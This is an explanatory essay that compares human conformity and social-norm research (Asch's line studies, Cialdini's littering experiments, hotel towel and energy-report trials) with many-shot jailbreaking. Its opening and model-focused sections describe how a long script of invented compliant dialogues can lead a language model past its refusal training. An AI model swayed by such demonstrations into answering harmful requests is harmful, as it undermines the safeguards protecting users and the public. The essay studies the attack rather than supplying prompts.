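# Social Proof in People and Many-Shot Jailbreaking in Language Models

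## What are social proof and many-shot jailbreaking, and when would they share a mechanism?

Social proof is the tendency to treat what others do as a sign of what is correct or acceptable. Many-shot jailbreaking is a way to get a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer requests it would normally refuse. The user first shows the model dozens or hundreds of examples of an assistant complying. Social psychologists have studied conformity since the 1930s, and AI researchers described the many-shot effect in 2024.

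In a typical case of social proof, visitors to a hospital parking garage littered more when the floor was already dirty, although most people think littering is wrong. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, watched visitors return to their cars and find a large handbill under the windshield wiper. With no bins nearby, visitors could either take the handbill into the car or drop it on the floor, which the researchers had either cleared or strewn with handbills, candy wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups. The state of the setting still influenced littering in a 2021 replication, according to *Social Norms*, a chapter from the open-science teaching network FORRT.

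Language models ordinarily decline some requests, such as those for help with something dangerous or illegal. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes a way to get around these refusals by placing the request at the end of a very long script of invented conversations in which an assistant readily answers harmful questions. The model still refuses after a handful of these conversations, but it often answers after a very large number.

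The only change is the number of examples of rule-breaking that the visitor or the model sees; neither is given an argument for breaking the rule. The similarity may end there. If the two effects share a mechanism, decades of experiments on people can help predict how models behave, including how many examples it takes to produce the effect and what would undo it. Otherwise, those experiments will mislead anyone who relies on them to understand models.

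### What people take from the behaviour of others

Social proof rests on everyday reasoning, which Cialdini and colleagues put this way: "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." People who copy what most others are doing usually choose well, and they save the effort of working the matter out alone.

A descriptive norm is a belief about what most people do. A commuter follows one when he stands on the right of an escalator because he sees everyone else doing so. An injunctive norm is a belief about what most people approve or disapprove of. For example, people know that others in a queue would object to someone cutting in, even if they don't know how often it happens.

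People mostly do what they approve of, so the two kinds of norm usually encourage the same behaviour and are easy to confuse. They conflict in the littered garage, where the litter is evidence that people drop things there, but the driver still knows that people disapprove of it. Cialdini and colleagues also argued that a norm guides behaviour mainly when something draws attention to it, so a rule that nearly everyone supports can still have little effect at a given moment.

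In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons people follow others. Informational influence is an influence to accept what one learns from another person as evidence about reality. Normative influence is an influence to conform to another's positive expectations, meaning expectations that bring solidarity when one meets them and alienation when one doesn't. The textbook chapter *The Many Varieties of Conformity* gives an example of each. A passenger who lands at an unfamiliar airport follows the other passengers, assuming that they know the way to the baggage carousel, which is informational influence. Someone who buys shoes they can't really afford in order to be liked is responding to normative influence, and may privately think the purchase foolish.

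The two usually occur together. A new employee copies colleagues because they presumably know how things are done, and also because it is pleasant to be liked. The textbook chapter cites a 1991 argument by Turner that the two may not be fully separable. The distinction is still useful for a comparison with machines, because influence through evidence could in principle work on anything that learns from evidence, while influence through a wish for approval requires something that wants approval, or at least behaves as if it did.

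Deutsch and Gerard counted the self as a source of normative influence, since a person who has committed to a judgment feels some pressure to stick to it. This is relevant to language models because the examples in a many-shot prompt show an assistant responding, and that is the role the model is about to play.

### How a language model uses its context

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number for its strength. Developers set the weights by training. In the first stage, pre-training, the network receives the beginning of a document (a book, a news article, a forum thread) and predicts what comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a worked multiplication correctly requires the algorithm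 for multiplication, and that continuing a forum discussion requires some model of the people in it, including their goals and writing styles.

The model predicts one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It takes in all the text so far, which is its context, and assigns a probability to every possible next token:

P(next token | context, weights)

The software then picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats the step. A component called attention lets the network rely most on the parts of the context that are relevant to the prediction, even when they are far back.

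This setup isn't specific to conversation. A chatbot works because developers format the conversation as a script, with turns for a user and an assistant, and have the model continue the assistant's part. A model fresh from pre-training can already do this to some extent. Marks and colleagues recall that Askell and colleagues got a rudimentary helpful assistant in 2021 by placing fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's own. Many-shot jailbreaking uses the same method, but with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

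Developers then adjust the weights further, rewarding the answers they want from the assistant and penalising those they don't. Refusal training is the part of this training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the traditional version at OpenAI, in which the model learns either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seems to intend. With GPT-5, the company moved to training that grades the safety of the answer instead. The model can now give a general reply to a request with both innocent and harmful uses, leaving out the dangerous detail, but it still refuses plainly malicious requests.

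Under either scheme, training changes the model's weights. Companies may also add separate filters to catch harmful inputs or outputs, but the model's own tendency to refuse is part of the same network that predicts text. The training and the examples in the prompt therefore both influence the same calculation, the probability of the next token.

The formula shows two ways of changing what a model does. Training changes the weights, whereas a user can change only the context, but that alone can have a large effect. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) studied this effect, called in-context learning, in the model GPT-3. If the context contains some English sentences with their French translations, then one more English sentence, the model is expected to supply the French, with no change to its weights. Each example is called a shot. Brown and colleagues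 typically used 10 to 100 shots, because GPT-3's context held only 2,048 tokens. By April 2024 some models could take in a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels and enough for hundreds of complete conversations.

*Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024), the research paper behind Anthropic's post, used that room for demonstrations of behaviour that developers try to prevent. Anthropic therefore treats many-shot jailbreaking as a special case of in-context learning in which each shot is an invented conversation.

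Brown and colleagues deliberately left it open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in training. Jailbreaking raises the same question, since a long run of compliant exchanges might teach the model a new habit or might serve as evidence about which of the many characters in its training text the assistant is.

### Three senses of "same mechanism"

Whether two effects share a mechanism depends on the level at which we describe them. The neuroscientist David Marr developed what became a standard way of distinguishing these levels. He explains it with a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982).

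A cash register can be explained at three levels, which Marr called computational theory, representation and algorithm, and hardware implementation. The first level covers what problem the machine solves and why it solves that one. It adds, because addition fits our ideas of a correct bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, splitting the shopping into two piles leaves the total unchanged, and returning an item cancels its price. The second level covers the procedure the machine uses to add. It might use Arabic numerals, start from the rightmost digit and carry. The third level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the cash register but share no physical parts with it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to human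 minds and language models side by side.

The visitor and the model cannot share machinery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the "neurons" of a neural network as only loosely inspired by biological ones. Marks and colleagues, who are otherwise willing to compare AI assistants with people, call the architecture of language models very different from that of human brains. But a difference in machinery doesn't show that the visitor and the model face different problems or follow different procedures.

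On the social-proof account, the visitor is working out what is acceptable in this garage, and the model was trained to predict what comes next in a text. One can argue that these are the same problem, since both require inferring a kind of situation from a sample of the behaviour it produced. Ku and colleagues note that predicting text accurately requires implicit inferences about the events it describes, so researchers can compare models, much as psychologists compare people, with ideal Bayesian reasoners, which revise their beliefs in proportion to the evidence. One objection is that the visitor can be wrong about what is acceptable, whereas a model that continues a script of compliance with more compliance has predicted the script correctly, regardless of what a good assistant should have done.

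Two different problems can look the same until a test distinguishes them. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in written text. Anyone who saw only the results for lists of 30 letters would have concluded that the model simply counts.

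Even if people and language models were solving the same problem, they might use different procedures. Marr and Tomaso Poggio devised two successive algorithms for judging depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Both solved the same problem, but experiments on human perception favoured the second over the first as an account of the brain. Marr argued that "Different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways" when one pushes them to their limits or withholds information they need.

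### Tests that could tell the mechanisms apart

The garage study shows how such a test works on social behaviour. A dirty floor might encourage littering because it shows what most people do there, because people imitate whatever they see, or because one more handbill does little damage to an already filthy floor. To separate these explanations, Cialdini and colleagues had an accomplice drop a handbill on a clean floor in front of some visitors. If people simply imitate, or litter because they think the floor is already spoiled, these visitors should litter more. If they follow descriptive norms, they should litter less, because the accomplice draws attention to a floor that nearly everyone else has kept clean.

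Five tests of this sort bear on the comparison between people and models:

- How does influence grow with the number of people or examples? It might level off early or keep climbing. Curves of the same shape would be weak evidence for a shared procedure, since many unrelated processes have diminishing returns. A clear difference in shape would count more heavily against one.
- One person in a crowd may keep the rule, and one reply in a long run of compliant replies may be a refusal. If the balance of examples is what matters, a single exception among fifty should change little. If unanimity has a force of its own, the exception should change a lot.
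- It may matter who acted. People give different weight to strangers, friends and experts, and they also try to stay consistent with their own past conduct. The examples in a many-shot prompt appear as the assistant's own earlier turns. Should the effect depend on that, the nearest human counterpart may be sticking to one's habits, and the crowd would be the wrong comparison.
- Being observed should matter to anyone who is seeking approval. Deutsch and Gerard predicted that normative influence would weaken when people believe that nobody can identify their judgment, whereas evidence is just as good in private. With a model, an experimenter can vary whether the context suggests that someone is watching. The outcome is harder to interpret there, because much of the training that shaped the assistant rewarded answers that people liked.
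- The content of the examples may or may not have to match the act that follows. Litter on a floor is evidence about littering, and it is a further question whether it loosens other rules as well. Compliant answers on one harmful topic might likewise weaken refusals on that topic alone or on all of them. A narrow effect would look like copying. A broad one would suggest an inference about how far rules apply here at all or, in the model's case, about what kind of assistant is speaking.

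## Why do people go along with a group?

To find out how much conformity is informational and how much is normative, psychologists varied how clear the right answer was, who could hear the participant's answer, and the consequences of a mistake.

In experiments published in 1935, Muzafer Sherif asked people to judge how far a small light had moved in a completely dark room. The light was stationary but seemed to move because the eye had nothing to compare it with, so the question had no clear answer. Macmillan's *9.1 How Others Influence Our Behavior*, a textbook section, describes how participants judged first alone and then in groups of three, where their differing estimates converged. Sherif also found that people who had started in a group stayed close to its range when they later judged alone. They no longer had anyone there to please, so they had probably accepted the group's estimate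 as their own.

Sherif's participants had good reason to rely on one another, since the light was still and none of them could measure how far it seemed to move. Solomon Asch wanted to know what people would do when they could see that the group was wrong.

### Asch's line experiment

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes an experiment in which a student joined what looked like an eyesight test in a classroom. The experimenter showed a vertical line next to three others, and each person in turn said aloud which of the three had the same length. The others, usually seven to nine students, were secretly working with Asch. The real participant sat second to last, so he heard almost everyone else's answer before giving his own.

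The session had 18 rounds. In six of them the accomplices answered correctly, which made them more believable. In the other 12 they all gave the same obviously wrong answer, such as matching a 3-inch line with one of 4¼ inches. Asch told them not to argue with the participant, look directly at him or act surprised at his answers.

The 123 participants, all white male students from three American colleges, gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time in those 12 rounds. Another 37 students, who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, were wrong 0.7% of the time.

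The 36.8% figure is the share of answers that followed the group, not the share of people who conformed. Among participants, 24% never gave a wrong answer, and 27% gave one in eight or more of the 12 rounds, including six people who went along every time. The most common number of errors was zero, and Asch stressed that most answers were correct, so participants still relied more on what they saw than on what the group said.

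The pressure hardly increased as the disagreements continued. Asch showed the same lines in the same order in both halves of the session, and participants made an average of 2.11 errors in the first half and 2.29 in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. He cautioned that a longer series might give a different result. Even so, a language model that gives way only after dozens of examples behaves differently from most of these students, who had settled on how to respond within a few rounds.

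Some participants compromised between the correct answer and the group's. In half of the 12 rounds, the accomplices chose the worse of the two wrong lines, and about a fifth of participants' errors in those rounds were choices of the other wrong line. In 49 of these 50 milder errors, the chosen line was between the correct line and the group's choice in length. In the remaining one, it was on the other side of the correct line, so choosing it brought the participant no closer to the group.

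### What participants said afterwards

Asch's team interviewed the participants right after the session. Many had first looked for an innocent explanation, such as an optical illusion or a misunderstanding of the instructions. One had begun to think the others were measuring the width of the lines. As the disagreements continued, participants began to wonder who was wrong, and many suspected themselves, including one who blamed his glasses. Few seriously suspected a trick, and Asch thought this was because they had come to doubt themselves so quickly.

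Asch thought participants gave in mainly because they could not bear to look different when the difference might expose a defect. One man who had followed the group ten times said, "It was more pleasant to agree than to disagree." Doubt and embarrassment reinforced each other, because a man who thought his eyesight was failing also wanted to hide it.

The students who resisted the group had often felt the same pressure. Among those with at most two errors, 45% admitted they had been tempted to answer as the others did, compared with 85% of those with three or more. Some of the most independent students even believed the group was probably right, but they reported what they saw because the experimenter had asked them to.

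When the interviewers showed participants some of the lines they had misjudged, every participant answered correctly. Most had apparently seen the lines correctly the first time too. But a few were astonished at their earlier answers, and a very few insisted they had always reported what they saw.

These interviews are weak evidence about motives, because participants who had followed the group did not recall their own behaviour accurately. Some who had followed it ten or twelve times remembered doing so only once or twice, which Asch attributed mainly to shame. Almost all the participants valued independence, whether or not they had followed the group, and none defended conformity. Those who had followed the group had broken a rule they still believed in, like the people who litter in a dirty garage.

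### Answering when nobody can tell who you are

Asch's participants had to answer aloud in front of the group, so his results mix the effect of the evidence in the group's answers with the effect of being heard. Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two by repeating the experiment with 101 students at New York University. Some answered aloud, face to face with three accomplices, a number Asch had found about as effective as eight.

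Other participants answered anonymously. Partitions hid them from one another, and they pressed buttons instead of speaking. Each believed that he was the third of four people to answer and that the lights on his panel showed what the others had chosen. In fact, all four were real participants who believed the same thing, and an accomplice controlled the lights.

The students judged one series of lines while looking at them and another from memory, a few seconds after the experimenter removed them. They had 24 chances across the two series to follow a wrong majority. In three versions of the anonymous experiment, they also wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's.

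| Situation | Average errors out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on a pad and then erased | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on an unsigned sheet | 1.37 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 |

About five-sixths of the errors remained when the students answered anonymously. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people treat the judgments of others as evidence even without pressure to agree. They compared this to how someone may well change his mind when a reliable measuring instrument contradicts his eyes, even though he isn't seeking approval.

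But the size of the remainder is uncertain, because the two conditions had only 13 students each and many students in the anonymous one had not realised that nobody could identify their answers. Deutsch and Gerard thought that clearer instructions would have reduced the errors further.

The prize shows how strong the wish to meet others' expectations can be. The researchers told some of the anonymous students that their group was one of twenty, and that every member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of tickets to a Broadway play. Every member's mistakes counted against the group, so copying a wrong answer could only hurt its chances. Yet these students made more than twice as many errors as the other anonymous students. Seven of the 15 mentioned, without prompting, that they had felt an obligation to the others, while nobody did in the version without a prize.

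One could object that a prize also makes teammates try harder, which would make their answers better evidence. Deutsch and Gerard replied that participants in both versions had every reason to think the others were able and trying to be accurate.

Writing down an answer beforehand helped people resist the group, even when they used a child's magic pad, which wiped the answer away before anyone else could see it. Deutsch and Gerard suggested that the pad kept people from misremembering their first judgment, and that acting on a judgment makes it firmer. Writing the answer on paper had a much larger effect. The researchers suspected that students thought others might read even the unsigned sheet, so they may have resisted the group, despite their fear of looking different, because they were also afraid of looking inconsistent.

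Giving in also seemed to make it easier to give in again. Across all conditions, students were more likely to follow the group when they judged from memory. Those who began with the memory series made more errors overall (5.71 on average) than those who began with the lines in view (4.12).

Other researchers put more weight on the wish to fit in. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) describes conformity in experiments like Asch's as mainly compliance, meaning that people go along in public and keep their own view in private. The interviews partly support this, since participants could see the lines correctly once the group had gone. But this doesn't rule out informational influence, because someone can see that a line is too long and still think that eight people are more likely to be right than he is. One of Asch's participants, who followed the group only once, said he would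 have bet on the others.

### Other countries and later decades

Asch's participants were young American men in the early 1950s, and some critics thought the political climate of the time had made them unusually timid. Attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results. Perrin and Spencer could not reproduce his result with British students around 1980, but several other European teams found about as much conformity as Asch had.

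Bond and Smith combined 133 experiments from 17 countries, with a total of 4,627 participants. They included only experiments in which a single adult judged lines against a unanimous majority, and they accounted for differences such as group size and the share of women. Conformity in the United States had fallen since the 1950s. It also tended to be higher in collectivist countries, where people put the goals of their family or group before their own. Data from three separate international surveys of values supported this pattern.

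There is less evidence for the finding about culture than the total number of experiments suggests, because 97 were done in the United States and only 36 in the other 16 countries. Most participants everywhere were students. Conformity may also depend on who is in the group. One study found less conformity in Japan than in the United States, but a later study there found much more conformity among friends than among strangers.

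Recent replications still find the effect, even if it has declined in the United States. Franzen and Mader, in *The power of social influence* (2023), repeated Asch's experiment with 210 students at the University of Bern. Each sat with five accomplices, who answered wrongly in six out of ten rounds. The students were wrong 33% of the time in those rounds, close to Asch's figure. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, a record of attempts to replicate Asch, lists another successful replication from 2019, in which participants in Bosnia and Herzegovina followed the majority 35.4% of the time.

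Franzen and Mader also paid about half of their students one Swiss franc for every correct answer, on top of 20 francs for taking part. Students who are paid this way lose money if they give a wrong answer just to fit in. Those who believe the group is right have much less reason to resist, and payment could even encourage them to follow it. With payment, the error rate fell to 25%. An earlier experiment by Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader review, found that a reward reduced conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult one. This fits the idea that people follow others for approval when the answer is obvious and for information when it isn't, although Baron's experiment was small and one franc is a weak incentive to test the idea with.

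The same students then answered five political questions after hearing the accomplices all say yes or all say no. When the accomplices wanted trade unions to have more power, 72% of the students agreed, compared with 29% when the accomplices were against it. Across the five questions the average gap was 38 percentage points.

Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38% and find it strikingly close to their result for lines, but the two numbers measure different things. The error rate for lines compares people under pressure with people who, left alone, make almost no mistakes. The political figure compares two groups under pressure in opposite directions, so the influence of either majority on its own was probably smaller than 38%. The political questions were also mild, and many students may not have had a firm opinion on them.

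### From judging lines to hurting someone

Stanley Milgram, best known for his experiments on obedience to authority, was intrigued by Asch's results, but naming the wrong line harms nobody, and he wanted to study something that mattered more. According to Macmillan's account of his work, he wanted to know whether other people could pressure someone into acting against their conscience, such as by hurting a stranger.

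Milgram's *Group Pressure and Action Against a Person* (1964) tested this question using pressure from peers. The participant and two accomplices acted as a team of teachers. Whenever a learner made a mistake, each teacher proposed a level of electric shock as punishment, and the team gave the lowest level proposed. The two accomplices proposed a stronger shock after each mistake. The learner, also an accomplice, received no real shocks but protested as they seemed to grow stronger.

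Under this rule, the participant could keep every shock at the mildest level by proposing it, whatever his teammates proposed. In the control condition, participants chose the level without teammates and mostly kept to weak shocks. Those with teammates went much higher on average, although many stopped well short of what the other two proposed.

The control condition rules out the idea that people simply drift towards stronger shocks when they have the chance, but it doesn't show why the teammates had such an effect. Participants may have been afraid of looking soft, or they may have taken the others' calm as a sign that the shocks were acceptable. Unlike Deutsch and Gerard, Milgram did not compare public proposals with anonymous ones.

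Even so, this is the closest of these experiments to many-shot jailbreaking, because the participant repeatedly sees others do something harmful before deciding what to do himself. But the teammates also raised the level step by step and sat next to him, and either of these could have contributed to the result.

### The marks of human conformity

These experiments show four features of conformity that one can also look for in a language model. People follow a group more readily when they answer in public. They fear standing out, and they come to doubt judgments they would make correctly on their own. They also differ greatly from one another, even when they face the same group and lines.

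The differences between people were stable within a session. Asch's participants who made no errors in the first half averaged 0.33 errors in the second, and those who made the maximum of six averaged 5.7. Nobody has found a reliable way to predict who will conform. Franzen and Mader measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and five broad personality traits. In the sample as a whole, only openness to experience was clearly linked to conformity, with more open students conforming less. Franzen and Mader want that result replicated before anyone relies on it.

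Asch saw two ways to explain the stability. Some people may be better at trusting their own judgment when others disagree. Or people may give in or hold out in the first few rounds for some accidental reason, then carry on because they have already committed themselves. Asch's results fit both explanations, and he thought telling them apart would require watching the same people in several situations.

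## What happens when people learn that others keep or break a rule?

Asch's participants sat in the same room as the people who disagreed with them. More often, people learn what others do from traces and reports, such as litter on a floor, a card in a hotel bathroom or a comparison on an electricity bill. In these cases nobody is waiting to hear their answer, so the fear of standing out should matter less. A language model reading a transcript is in a similar position, since the people in the examples can't react to what it does next.

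### Litter in a garage

Cialdini and colleagues watched 139 visitors return to their cars in a hospital garage where the floor was either littered or clean. Some visitors had just seen an accomplice drop a handbill, while others had only seen the accomplice walk past. On the littered floor, 41% of visitors dropped their own handbill, compared with 11% on the clean floor.

| | Clean floor | Littered floor |
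|---|---|---|
| Accomplice walked past | 14% | 32% |
| Accomplice dropped a handbill | 6% | 54% |

On the clean floor, littering fell from 14% to 6% after the accomplice littered. This counts against simple imitation, but the group was so small that the drop could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that the accomplice made the gap in littering between the two floors much wider, presumably by drawing attention to what everyone else had done there.

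The researchers then looked for the same fall in littering when people saw litter but nobody dropping it. At an amusement park, they gave handbills to 358 visitors who were about to turn onto a path with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 handbills already on the ground. The share who littered was 18% when the path was clean, 10% when it had one handbill, and about 40% when it had eight or sixteen. The dip at one handbill could again have been chance, so they repeated the test in a women's dormitory with 484 residents and a more conspicuous piece of litter, the hollowed-out end of a watermelon. Among residents who found a flier in their mailbox, 10.7% dropped it when the floor was clean, 3.6% when the rind lay there alone, and 26.7% when there was litter everywhere. Chance was an unlikely explanation for this second dip.

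Cialdini and colleagues argued that a lone piece of litter makes people notice how clean the rest of the place is. If so, an example of rule-breaking can strengthen a rule as long as it looks like an exception. They also considered that people may dislike anyone who would litter in a clean place and not want to resemble them.

The dip has not replicated well. In the 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues, a single piece of litter had the opposite of its original effect, and FORRT describes it as enough to lead people to break the rule. Cialdini and Jacobson (2021) replied in *The role of perceptual and decisional narrowing in replicating* that features of the new studies had put participants in a state of high arousal, which narrows what people notice and consider. That is possible, but the explanation came after the results, and the effect needs a new test that both sides accept beforehand.

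In the amusement park study, the influence of the examples had stopped growing by the eighth handbill, although this estimate is imprecise because there were about 60 people for each number of handbills. A many-shot prompt, by contrast, would barely have begun to work with eight examples.

In most other field experiments, litter also encouraged littering. Ramos and Torgler found that more than half of the academics they observed littered in a messy common area, compared with 18% in a tidy one. But in a 1977 study by Crump and colleagues, visitors to a picnic area littered less when it was already dirty. *The Power of a Bad Example* (2015) may explain why results differ. The researchers drastically reduced street cleaning for three months in a randomly chosen part of a residential area. Some residents began to clean up after themselves, perhaps because they could no longer leave the cleaning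 to the city, but the tendency to litter more was stronger.

It is less certain that people litter in dirty places because of what they infer about others. Recycling Magazine's *Disgust drives littering* (2026) reports on three studies by Jacob Sohlberg and Peter Esaiasson in poorer residential areas of Sweden, Finland and Denmark. They too found that dirty waste stations lead to more improper disposal, but they attribute this to disgust. Someone who doesn't want to touch a filthy container may leave a bag beside it without concluding anything about what the neighbours do.

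### Litter that someone has swept up

Disgust and damage do not easily explain the results of another garage experiment, which began by accident. On a windy day, the researchers' litter blew against a wall and formed a neat line, as if someone had swept it there. Almost nobody littered that day, even after seeing the accomplice do so.

Cialdini and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 127 visitors. The amount of litter in the garage was always the same, but for some visitors the researchers had swept it into three large piles. When the litter was scattered, 45% of visitors littered if the accomplice dropped a handbill, compared with 33% if the accomplice just walked past. When it was in piles, 18% littered if the accomplice dropped a handbill, compared with 29% if the accomplice just walked past.

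Both floors gave plenty of evidence that people litter in this garage. The piles also suggested that someone disapproved, which was enough to reverse the accomplice's influence. The accomplice's effect differed reliably between the two floors, although the effect on either floor alone was not reliable.

A reminder that others disapprove of something can also affect how people behave in a new setting. In *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, drawing attention to the rule against littering reduced littering in both clean and dirty places, and even in places other than where people had received the reminder. Drawing attention to what most people do had a much narrower effect. In three later experiments with 552 adults, Cialdini and colleagues found that people followed the rule against littering only when something had made them think about it.

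The piles of litter are relevant to models because refusal training resembles a rule about what is approved, and the examples in a many-shot prompt resemble litter. If the human pattern applied to models, the examples would work partly by drawing attention away from the rule, and a well-placed reminder would draw attention back to it.

### Towels in hotel bathrooms

To put social proof to use, researchers began telling people directly what others did. Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008), in *A Room with a Viewpoint*, tested two cards asking hotel guests to reuse their towels. One appealed to the environment, and the other added that almost 75% of guests who were asked had reused their towels. 35.1% of guests reused their towels with the first card and 44.1% with the second, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

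In a second experiment, the most effective card said that 75% of earlier guests in the same room had reused their towels. Of the guests who saw it, 49.3% reused theirs, compared with 42.8% across the cards about hotel guests in general, citizens, or men and women. This is odd, because the behavior of earlier guests in one room is no better a guide to proper conduct than that of guests in the whole hotel. Other participants also rated being a guest in a particular room as far less important to their identity than being a citizen or being male or female. Goldstein and colleagues suggested that people learn to follow the customs of their immediate surroundings and do so even where it makes no sense.

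*A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited* (Bohner and Schlüter, 2014) could not reproduce either result in Germany. Across 724 recorded cases in one hotel, guests reused their towels 83.7% of the time with the environmental card and 81.9% of the time with the cards about other guests. Reuse was lower with the card about guests in the same room (78.0%) than with the card about hotel guests in general (85.6%). In a second hotel, reuse was higher with any card than with none, but information about other guests again did not increase it further.

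More than 80% of these guests already reused their towels, so there was little room for improvement. A message claiming that 75% of guests do so may even have cited a lower rate than they would have reached anyway. However, Bohner and Schlüter also describe an experiment at an American resort, with almost 400 observations per condition, in which information about other guests had no effect until the researchers added that those guests thought saving energy was important.

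*Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Can Reconcile Seemingly Inconsistent Results* (Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers, 2016) combined seven towel studies, most of which had found no significant effect. The combined data were about 37 times more likely if the messages worked than if they did not (the Bayes factor).

Carlsson et al. (2017) objected that this method treats all the guests as if they had taken part in one study. Hotels differ in how many guests reuse towels anyway and in how many receive each card, so combining their guests can create or exaggerate a difference. In their example from the same data, adding a third study with a smaller effect than the first two raised the average under this method, when it should have lowered it.

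When Carlsson et al. kept the studies separate, the Bayes factor fell to between 7 and 12, assuming the effect is the same in every hotel. If the effect varies even slightly between hotels, the evidence becomes moderate or inconclusive. They found no sign of publication bias. The messages may well work, but the estimated effect is small, equivalent to raising reuse from 35% to about 40%.

### Comparisons with the neighbours

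A message about the average can reach people both above and below it. In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) hung notes on the doors of 290 homes in San Marcos, California. Each note gave the household's own electricity use and the neighbourhood average. Half the homes also received a hand-drawn face, smiling if they had used less than the average and frowning if they had used more.

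When the note had no face, heavy users cut their consumption from 21.47 to 20.25 kilowatt-hours a day over the following week. Light users raised theirs from 10.38 to 11.27 after learning that they used less than others. Light users whose note also had a smiling face hardly changed their consumption (10.34 to 10.58). The results were similar three weeks after a second note.

This is the best-known evidence that learning what others do can make good behaviour worse, but every home in the experiment received a note. A household that uses unusually little electricity for two weeks, perhaps because of a trip, will usually use more later, whether or not anyone tells it about the neighbours. Households that use unusually large amounts will tend to use less later for the same reason. This tendency, called regression to the mean, would produce the same pattern without any social influence.

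*The power of regression to the mean* (2015) describes two experiments in which students reported how much fruit or how many unhealthy snacks they ate. Half of them then got a message telling them how they compared with the average. In both experiments, the students who got the message changed no more than those who didn't.

Regression to the mean alone can't explain a difference between light users who received the smile and those who didn't, since it should affect both groups equally. But by the test statistics Schultz and colleagues report, the difference was small enough to be chance after the first week and only barely too large to be chance later on. The rise among light users and the smile's effect on it are therefore plausible results from one modest experiment, but neither is well established.

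A company called Opower mailed households reports that compared their energy use with that of similar homes nearby, along with signs of approval and advice on saving energy. In *Social norms and energy conservation*, Allcott (2011) analysed randomised trials of these reports with 600,000 American households. The reports reduced electricity use by 2.0% on average, about as much as a short-term price increase of 11 to 20% would.

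The heaviest tenth of users cut their consumption by 6.3% and the lightest tenth by 0.3%, so the light users did not increase theirs. To test whether the signs of approval kept light users steady, Allcott compared otherwise nearly identical households just above and just below the cut-offs between approval categories, and found that the category made no significant difference.

Some people do react against such reports. In a 2018 retrospective on their work, Schultz and colleagues cite an analysis by Costa and Kahn in which one group of heavy energy users increased their consumption. These were politically conservative households that neither gave to environmental organisations nor paid extra for renewable energy. Schultz and colleagues think these households saw energy saving as the norm of a group they didn't want to belong to.

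The reports also had lasting effects. According to J-PAL's *Opower*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, households cut their energy use when a report arrived and then gradually increased it again, but these increases became smaller over time. Households that stopped receiving reports after two years still used about 2% less electricity than those that had never received any. In-context learning has no equivalent lasting effect because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

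### How much do such messages change behaviour?

Results vary so much between studies that the average is more informative than any single result, but it depends on which studies get published. If journals prefer positive findings, small studies will be published mainly when they happen to overestimate the effect.

This problem led to a dispute in 2022 over nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose. Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of about 0.43 standard deviations, which would move a typical person past about two-thirds of people who weren't nudged. When Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for publication bias, the estimate fell to 0.04, or almost zero. They added that the effects varied widely, so some nudges might still work.

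Those data covered many kinds of nudge, including automatic enrolment and reminders as well as messages about what others do. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) estimates the effect of such messages more directly, using 89 studies of health behaviour with 85,759 participants. It found a small benefit, which disappeared after the researchers adjusted for publication bias. They interpreted the adjusted result as moderate evidence that the messages have no effect on average.

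Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the correction pulls estimates towards zero twice, once through its starting assumption about how large effects tend to be and again by averaging in a model that assumes no effect. If so, an estimate near zero is weak evidence that the true effect is zero.

This warning about one statistical method is fair, but there are other reasons for similar doubts. In *Social Norms and Charitable Giving*, Chapman, Spence and colleagues found a link between norms and giving only in published research and in studies that were not preregistered, where selective reporting is easiest. A trial in workplace cafeterias, published in December 2025, found no evidence that messages about a growing trend towards meat-free meals led more people to choose them. Trials on drinking and other habits have had slightly better results, with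 an average reduction of about 0.12 standard deviations.

The energy trials deserve the most weight because they were very large and measured behaviour with electricity meters. They suggest an effect of around 2%, which includes the influence of the energy-saving tips. So for most behaviour, a message about what others do probably changes the result by a few percentage points at most, and sometimes not at all.

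The gap in the garage, 41% versus 11%, was far larger. People may trust what they see more than what they read on a card. Unlike a message, a dirty floor also makes one more handbill less noticeable and suggests that nobody will punish the person who drops it, and these effects have little to do with norms.

### Theft, selfishness and bad company

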